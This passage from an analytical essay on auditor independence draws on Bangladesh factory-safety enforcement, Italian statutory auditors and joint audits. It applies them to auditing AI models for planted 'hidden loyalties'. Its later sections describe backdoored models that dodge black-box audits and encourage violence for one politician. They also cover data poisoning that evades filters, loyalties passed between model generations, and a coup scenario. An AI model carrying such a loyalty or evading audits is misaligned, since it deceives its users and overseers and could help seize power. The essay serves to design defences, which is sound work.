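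Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other campaign groups, argues that enforcement has weakened since then. The council sent 99 factories a second-stage warning in 2022, but 18 in the first ten months of 2024. It cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in those ten months of 2024.

One innocent explanation is that the worst factories had already left or made their repairs. The total is also less striking than the trend, since the council cut off 57 factories in a little over four years, about 13 a year, while the Accord had averaged roughly 12 a year up to September 2016. But the Accord was still carrying out its first inspections in part of that period, so its early rate may be a poor comparison.

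Other evidence supports the campaigners. The council changed its rules to give factories extra time if they seemed cooperative or had fixed 90 percent of the original faults, even if the remaining 10 percent included a missing fire alarm. According to the minutes of a March 2023 board meeting, "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now".

The most serious problem involved a sanction that the owners' associations controlled. In the 2019 settlement, the Accord gave up the immediate ban on an owner's other factories. In return, the BGMEA and its knitwear counterpart promised that when the programme cut off a factory, they would withdraw a customs document it needed to export. They had four weeks to do so, but took more than 13 months on average. At least 44 of the 57 factories were still exporting more than 60 days after the council cut them off, and at least 13 were still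 supplying brands that had signed the Accord. The ban on the owner's other factories was supposed to return if the associations missed the deadline, but the council never imposed it.

The council was also slow to inspect boilers. By December 2024, four years after the programme began, it had not completed boiler inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. A month later a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory in the programme, and injured at least 30 workers. The council had never reported inspecting that boiler. Brands as well as owners contributed to the delay. Those on the Accord's old committee had already argued against moving quickly for fear of antagonising the BGMEA. The brands' presence did little for the workers when brands and owners both wanted to avoid a dispute.

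The Clean Clothes Campaign and its co-authors are witness signatories of the Accord and want unions to have at least half the seats again, so they are not neutral. But most of their figures come from the council's own records and from trade data. They also quote the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank, which interviewed people at the council and heard that employers and government agencies put indirect pressure on the council's staff.

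The owners' seats have not given them complete control. In November 2025 the council began accepting complaints about matters other than safety, as the International Accord's *Statement* (2025) announced. In response, the BGMEA told its members not to answer the council's requests about such complaints, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025).

The current agreement in Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026. The International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* says that hundreds of factories have still not finished their repairs and that brands and unions are preparing to negotiate a renewal. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Thirteen years after Rana Plaza disaster, improvements needed* asks the brands to keep employers from interfering in any part of the programme.

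### What made factories carry out repairs

The Accord introduced several reforms at once, as the Gujarat experiment did, so we can't tell from its record how much each one contributed. The Alliance achieved a good deal without equal votes for unions or binding arbitration, using pooled fees, published reports and the threat of lost orders. The threat of lost orders was probably the main reason owners paid for repairs, since factories seldom lost even one customer over an ordinary social audit.

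*The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) found that the Accord achieved more on workplace safety than the Sustainability Compact, the main public reform after the disaster.

Legal force mattered most when a brand, rather than a factory, failed to meet its obligations. The magazine Dazed reports that in 2018 the two union federations obtained a $2.3m settlement from a brand to pay for fixing life-threatening hazards. Alliance members had made no comparable promise that a union could enforce.

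Publishing inspection reports helped when people with a stake in the findings read them. In 2014, managers at the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka resisted letting workers' representatives join an inspection. Six months later, union members used the inspection report to show that the building was carrying too much weight, and the Accord made an unannounced visit. The managers forced nine workers to resign, but the Accord eventually made the factory rehire them with back pay.

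The unions' votes seem to have mattered most for keeping enforcement strict once the owners resisted. Brands remained bound by the Accord after 2020, and the council kept publishing data, but sanctions became rarer and slower. The change reduced the unions' share and gave seats to the people under inspection, so it is unclear which did more damage. Campaigners could document the decline because much of the data was public, but their criticism did not by itself restore the sanctions.

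### A minority seat in Italy

An Italian listed company traditionally has both an outside audit firm and a board of statutory auditors (*collegio sindacale*), usually with three members. The board checks whether the directors obey the law and whether the company's controls and accounting systems are adequate. It also recommends an audit firm to the shareholders, who vote on the appointment.

Many of these companies have a controlling shareholder, often a family or the state, that could elect the whole board in an ordinary vote. Since 1998 the law has therefore reserved at least one seat for a candidate of the minority shareholders. After the Parmalat fraud, a law passed in December 2005 made that person the chair.

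Shareholders vote for competing lists of candidates. If a family owns 55 percent of the shares and a group of investment funds owns 8 percent, the family's list wins two of the three seats, and the funds' list wins the third, whose holder becomes chair. To present a list, shareholders need between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of the shares, depending on the size of the company. Those presenting a minority list must not have links to the controlling shareholder.

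The company pays all three statutory auditors, but the shareholders' meeting fixes their pay in advance for the full three-year term. The meeting can dismiss them only for good cause and with a court's approval. So *d* is low during the term, and a minority-elected chair who wants to be re-elected must please the funds rather than the family. The same funds hold shares in many companies and may have other seats to offer. A chair who hopes for one could become too eager to find fault, as an expert working for the prosecution might.

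The other two members can outvote the chair. But each member can individually carry out inspections and demand information from the directors, and a member who disagrees with a decision can have the reasons recorded. The minority's representative therefore doesn't need the majority's permission to look for evidence, although the board's reports to the market regulator still need the majority's agreement.

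There is little evidence on whether this works. Andrea Melis (2004), in *On the Role of the Board of Statutory Auditors in Italian Listed Companies*, found that these boards were weak monitors because they lacked independence from the controlling shareholder and access to the information they needed. Parmalat's statutory auditors did not expose its fraud. But both the study and the fraud predate the minority-elected chair, and later research has focused more on minority-elected directors than on auditors. In companies where nobody presents a minority list, the controlling shareholder can still fill every seat.

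### Two auditors chosen by the same client

France requires companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies from 1930 until 2005. The same shareholders choose both firms, usually from candidates the company has proposed, so neither firm answers to an opposing interest, even if the two are commercial rivals.

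Each firm may also rely on the other to do the work. Suppose a company's accounts contain an error that will cost its auditors €1m if they miss it (the figures here are invented). A search costs €150,000 and has a 50 percent chance of finding the error. A first search saves a single auditor €500,000 on average and a second saves another €250,000. Both savings exceed the cost of a search, so the auditor does both.

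If two firms share the loss equally, the first search is worth €250,000 to the firm that does it. A second search would cut the chance of missing the error from 50 to 25 percent, which is worth €125,000 to either firm, less than the search costs. The two firms together therefore search once, whereas a single auditor would have searched twice.

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014) presents a model in which pairing a large firm with a small one can make audits worse because of free-riding. The pairing can also let the client shop for an opinion within the audit by siding with whichever firm is more agreeable.

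Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied the end of Denmark's joint audit rule and found that joint audits had cost more, with no clear difference in quality. The French evidence is somewhat more favourable. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found that companies audited by two of the four largest firms had fewer signs of inflated profits than other companies. But the companies chose their own auditors, and careful companies may prefer two large firms.

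Letting minority shareholders choose the second firm might reduce the free-riding. In the example, that firm loses €25,000 on average by making the second search. The search has a 25 percent chance of finding an error that the firm's partner missed, so it would be worthwhile if such a find brought the firm more than €100,000 in profit from future work for those shareholders. But the same reward would give the firm a reason to present a doubtful item as an error.

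## A rival-faction team auditing an AI model for hidden loyalties

Brands and unions in Bangladesh shared control of a safety inspector because neither trusted the other to appoint one alone. Rival political parties might want a similar arrangement for an AI model that the government or the army relies on, if each feared the model secretly served the other. The auditors would look for a hidden loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately built into a model to serve a particular person or group without its users knowing.

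Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warned that a small group could use highly advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In one of their scenarios, AI systems with hidden loyalties pass their security tests, enter military service and later help to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think a developer's own leaders are most likely to plant such loyalties, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also manage it. Once a company uses AI to build its next AI, a chief executive could tell one loyal generation of models to plant the same loyalty in the next, without any other human needing to know.

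Hidden loyalties differ in how often they become active and how freely the model then acts, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the narrowest case, a model inserts one particular flaw into software whenever it sees a password. In the broadest, it checks every conversation for a chance to help its beneficiary and decides for itself how to do so. Researchers have built narrow loyalties into small models, but it is unclear whether current methods can produce broad ones.

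### Why a false clean finding may never come to light

Enron's false accounts were eventually exposed when the company ran out of money, and the inflated credit ratings were exposed when homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. A hidden loyalty might not affect a model's behavior for years, and when it does, a slanted briefing can pass for an ordinary mistake. If the loyalty helps someone seize power, that person may then control the courts and regulators that would have punished the auditor. Both *p* and *L* could therefore be very small in the comparison of *d* × *V* with *p* × *L*.

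Suppose *p* is 0.005 and *L* is $100m, so silence costs the auditor $0.5m on average. Reporting cost the assigned auditor in the earlier example $2.5m, five times as much, so even an assigned auditor does better to keep quiet. Changing who appoints the auditor may achieve little in this kind of audit unless bad audits also become easier to expose.

Auditors who find favouritism must also work out whether anyone intended it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model having information about who had made it. Musk's allies and opponents would probably interpret the same evidence differently.

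### Proposals so far

Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share information about their models' abilities, uses and safeguards with trusted outsiders, including legislators from all the major parties. This would let rival parties see the information but not choose the auditors.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), comes closer. The US government bodies that could check models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or a developer but none to look for loyalties to itself. It also has great influence over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law, so a company might slant its models to please officials without being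 asked. FAI wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps inside the GAO, the agency that studied audit firm rotation after Enron. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman's *Conflict of Interest* makes another version of the argument and suggests reviving Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment.

An evaluator that answers to Congress would be most useful when the president's opponents control Congress, because legislators have little reason to press for an audit that could embarrass a president of their own party.

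*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models and that private auditors do more of the routine work. Auditors could be appointed from a pool according to their expertise, with funding from both taxpayers and industry. The study did not measure which regimes worked best, and a public body may be no more neutral than the government it belongs to.

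Nobody appears to have proposed letting rival political factions appoint the members of an audit team. The design is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence for and against it comes from factories, courts and municipal accounts.

### Five ways to appoint the auditors

The table compares this hypothesis with the other main options. In the last two designs, each of two factions names one auditor.

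| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks | Developer | Developer, or the auditor's donors | Developer | Developer |
| Developer picks from a licensed list | Developer, among firms the state approves | Developer | Developer, and the state can revoke a licence | Developer |
| Neutral assignment, pooled fees | Assigning body | Common fund | Assigning body | Developer, unless a law compels it |
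| Factions pick, developer pays | Each faction | Developer | Each faction, for its own auditor | Developer, unless a law compels it |
| Factions pick, pooled fees | Each faction | Common fund | Each faction, for its own auditor | Developer, unless a law compels it |

If a developer's leaders are the people most likely to have planted a hidden loyalty, letting the developer pick the auditor is the worst arrangement for this kind of audit. Licensing would exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer with something to hide could still pick the licensed firm least likely to look closely.

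Neutral assignment of auditors has the best evidence behind it, from Gujarat, South Korea and the laboratory markets. But it requires an assigning body that both factions trust. In Gujarat, researchers assigned the auditors by lot, and nobody suspected them of having a stake in the factories. Where no such body exists, the factions can pick the auditors themselves, though someone must still decide which factions take part.

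The two faction designs differ only in who pays. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors' independence from the auditee on a scale from 0 to 3, and reserves the top grade for an auditor that someone other than the auditee both appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. An auditor picked by a faction but paid by the developer would not get that grade. But in the experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, a fixed fee from the audited firm made little difference when the firm had not chosen the auditor. A developer that could negotiate the fee would be a bigger problem, and a common fund prevents such negotiation at little extra cost.

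Factions could also choose a single auditor together, as brands and unions did in Bangladesh. For instance, each party could strike names from a list until one remained. This should produce an auditor whom neither side strongly distrusts, which may be better than a team of two partisans.

### When one appointee or both must raise the alarm

A calculation with invented figures shows the gains and losses from using a pair of partisan auditors. Suppose 5 percent of models have a hidden loyalty. A neutral auditor catches 60 percent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models. The friendly appointee, chosen by the faction the loyalty would help, catches 30 percent and raises a false alarm on 2 percent. The hostile appointee, chosen by the opposing faction, catches 80 percent and raises a false alarm on 25 percent. For a loyalty to the other side, the two appointees would swap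 roles.

If the two appointees make errors independently and either can raise the alarm, they miss a loyalty only when both fail to spot it, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent. A clean model also needs both to clear it, and the probability of that is 0.98 × 0.75 = 73.5 percent. Of 1,000 models, 50 have a loyalty and 950 do not. The table gives the results, with two neutral auditors for comparison.

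| Who can raise the alarm | Loyalties missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral auditor | 20 (40%) | 48 | 39% |
| Either of two rival appointees | 7 (14%) | 252 | 15% |
| Two rival appointees, if they agree | 38 (76%) | 5 | 72% |
| Either of two neutral auditors | 8 (16%) | 93 | 31% |
| Two neutral auditors, if they agree | 32 (64%) | 2 | 88% |

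If both appointees must agree on a finding, the friendly one can veto it. The pair then misses three-quarters of the hidden loyalties, and a determined faction could block every finding against its own side. If either appointee can report a finding alone, the pair catches most of the loyalties but also accuses many innocent developers.

Two neutral auditors do better than the rivals when both auditors must agree before raising an alarm. When either auditor can raise one alone, the neutral pair misses one more hidden loyalty in every 50 than the rivals do, but its alarms are twice as likely to be correct. On these figures, the argument for using rivals is strong only if neutral auditors are unavailable or nobody would believe them.

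The value of an alarm that is right 15 percent of the time depends on the response to it. If the alarm only delays a model's release, the delay is worthwhile when a real loyalty would do at least about seven times as much harm as the delay. A coup would easily meet that condition. If a neutral auditor also re-examines every model that either rival flags, the three together miss 48 percent of the loyalties, but a confirmed alarm is right 67 percent of the time.

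A clean report from an opponent is also more reassuring than one from a friend. The chance that the model has a hidden loyalty falls from 5 percent to 3.6 percent if the friendly appointee finds nothing, and to 1.4 percent if the hostile one finds nothing.

### Knowing whom to suspect

Experiments on small models help to show whether rivals are better at finding a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence, sabotage or similar acts. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

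Lamerton and Roger then tried five sets of fixed tests that used only what the models wrote. The tests never exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent, depending on the model and the method.

This result somewhat supports using rivals, because each party can readily name the people on the other side it most distrusts. Those names can greatly shorten the search. Suppose there are 50 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers, and each combination takes 20 test conversations. A full search takes 100,000 conversations, while a search limited to five suspected beneficiaries takes 10,000.

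A neutral auditor could instead ask each party which hidden loyalties it suspects. This would provide much of the benefit of a rival-faction team without giving partisans any power over the findings. But neither party would be likely to suggest a loyalty that served both.

Suspicious auditors also raise false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from the three altered models in 40 to 50 percent of attempts, and from the smallest unaltered model in 70 percent. A hostile appointee who pushes hard enough may therefore make a model with no hidden loyalty appear to have one.

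Lamerton and Roger suggest repeating the test with other politicians' names. In one set of fixed tests, the middle-sized model showed the loyalty 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others. A team could require such a comparison before anyone raises an alarm, which would remove some of the hostile appointee's false alarms and give the friendly appointee something to check. The comparison is possible because a hidden loyalty has a particular beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls this a foothold for defenders.

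### Reappointment and side deals

An auditor appointed by a faction no longer has to please the developer, but may have to please the faction. Suppose future appointments are worth $2m to the auditor, and reporting that the model is secretly loyal to the faction's own leader would cost the auditor 80 percent of that, or $1.6m on average. The auditor may also improve its chance of reappointment by accusing the other side, so it has an incentive to raise false alarms as well as to stay silent.

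A single long term with no reappointment would lower *d* but not remove the problem. Councillors on Brazil's audit courts keep their seats until retirement, but are still lenient towards mayors from the party that appointed them. Forensic experts shifted their scores towards the side that had hired them, mostly without noticing.

Appointees might also take money or favours to stay silent. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this in a 1986 paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and the worker may offer a bribe for hiding it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

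Suppose exposure would cost a developer $100m. A single auditor would need a reward of at least $100m for publishing the evidence to make a bribe pointless. If either of two appointees can publish it, the developer must buy the silence of both, so a reward of $50m each is enough. Requiring both to agree before anyone publishes prevents false alarms, but it also makes corruption cheaper, because the developer needs to bribe only one of them, and each reward has to be $100m again.

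A party might gain a great deal politically by exposing a model that secretly served its opponents, and it would probably reward the appointee who did so. No audit fund would offer such a reward. This gives rival auditors an advantage over neutral ones, who gain little from finding a hidden loyalty.

The advantage disappears if the factions make a deal. Suppose one developer's model favours the first party and another's favours the second. Each party could ignore the loyalty that hurts it in return for the other's silence, without any money changing hands. The parties deal with each other constantly, so they could punish a betrayal later. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading assumes that the parties behind the auditors do not collude in ways the grades fail to account for. In Bangladesh, brands and factory owners both preferred to delay the boiler inspections, even though they were supposed to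 have different interests.

A third appointee with no ties to either party would make such a deal harder, as long as any of the three could publish evidence on their own. The parties would then try to influence who got the third seat.

### Access and shared tools

All five designs leave the developer in control of access to the model unless the law requires otherwise, which matters more in an audit for hidden loyalties than in most audits. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to FAI, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed.

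Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the training code, its full change history, and other relevant logs. Today's embedded evaluators get much less access under their contracts. Some writers treat restricted access as part of the wrongdoing. *Secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong post, includes cases in which access policies keep reasonable evaluators from getting the information they would need to find a loyalty.

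Even with full access to the training data, the team may not be able to detect a hidden loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in a model. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of such documents, an attacker needs to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. *AI Integrity* estimates that 250,000 documents would make up about 0.0003 percent of a very large model's training text. Some newer attacks are also disguised so well that filters miss them even when the defender knows the target.

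A developer could also show the auditors one model and release another. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and storing it in several places. Either faction could then check that the model in use is the one its auditor examined. Both auditors should have the same access, since a developer that wants favours from the party in power might otherwise show that party's auditor more.

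The auditors will probably use AI to examine AI, and the tools could themselves be loyal to the same person. If both appointees use the same tool, their errors will also no longer be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for an auditor that shares technology with the system it audits, and it works equally well for two auditors. If they miss a loyalty with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

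*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The friendly appointee misses 70 percent of loyalties (*m*₁ = 0.7) and the hostile one misses 20 percent (*m*₂ = 0.2). A correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 14 percent to 19.5 percent, so the friendly appointee would add almost nothing to what the hostile one finds alone. Each faction should therefore bring its own tools, preferably from a supplier other than the developer being audited.

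### Political control of the US testing centre

The United States already has a public body that could assign auditors or examine models itself. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

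*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, quoted two unnamed former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

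The move could have an innocent explanation. A White House official attributed it to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. More money would help, since its budget of $10m a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings.

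But if a president can move or dismiss the centre's leaders, *d* is high when they find that a model is loyal to the president or the president's allies. Unpublished reports also keep *p* low, because outsiders cannot check them. If this centre assigned the auditors, the assignment could look neutral on paper but serve the party in power.

A rival-faction team would be most useful in this situation. A president could influence their own party's appointee but could not dismiss the other party's appointee if the law protected that party's right to appoint. The protection would last only as long as the law did. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power, though removing them would at least warn the other side.

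### Testing auditors with planted loyalties

Marks and colleagues knew what their model was hiding, so they could tell which teams had found it. The same method could provide the backchecks that this kind of audit otherwise lacks. Someone would alter copies of a model to favour particular people, mix them with clean copies, and give them all to the auditors without saying which were altered. Banerjee and Aarne suggest similar tests for other defences, such as adding known bad samples to training data to see whether the filters catch them.

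Planted loyalties would raise *p* considerably. If an honest auditor catches 60 percent of them, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. An appointee who missed all five loyalties to their own party's leaders would struggle to explain this as honest error, especially after catching most of the loyalties to the other party's leaders.

To measure partisanship, testers could give each appointee 20 copies loyal to the appointee's own side and 20 loyal to the other. The friendly and hostile catch rates in the example would produce about 6 and 16 detections, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Smaller biases would require much larger samples. Testers would need nearly 400 copies of each kind to distinguish a 50 percent catch rate from a 60 percent one with reasonable confidence. They could use the clean copies to see which appointee raises too many false alarms. As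 in Gujarat, a common fund could then pay auditors for accuracy, so they would not profit from staying silent or from making constant accusations.

The auditors must be unable to tell the test models, which have loyalties planted in them, from the real one. Otherwise a partisan auditor could report the planted loyalties honestly and ignore one in the real model. The test models should therefore be altered copies of the model under audit, which requires the developer's help. But a developer that sees which loyalties the auditors miss learns how to hide one. An outside laboratory could make the copies under supervision and keep the results from the developer, and the fingerprints could help ensure that nobody releases an altered copy by mistake.

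Whoever plants the loyalties could also tip off one of the appointees. Each faction could instead prepare the tests for the other's appointee, since it would want the tests to be difficult and would have no reason to share the answers. It might make them impossibly hard, so a neutral auditor should attempt the same tests for comparison.

A good score would show that an auditor can find the kinds of loyalty that testers know how to plant. The loyalties Lamerton and Roger planted were narrow, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. A developer with better methods might build a loyalty that no existing test can detect, and an auditor who had found every planted loyalty in testing would report in good faith that the developer's model had no hidden loyalty.
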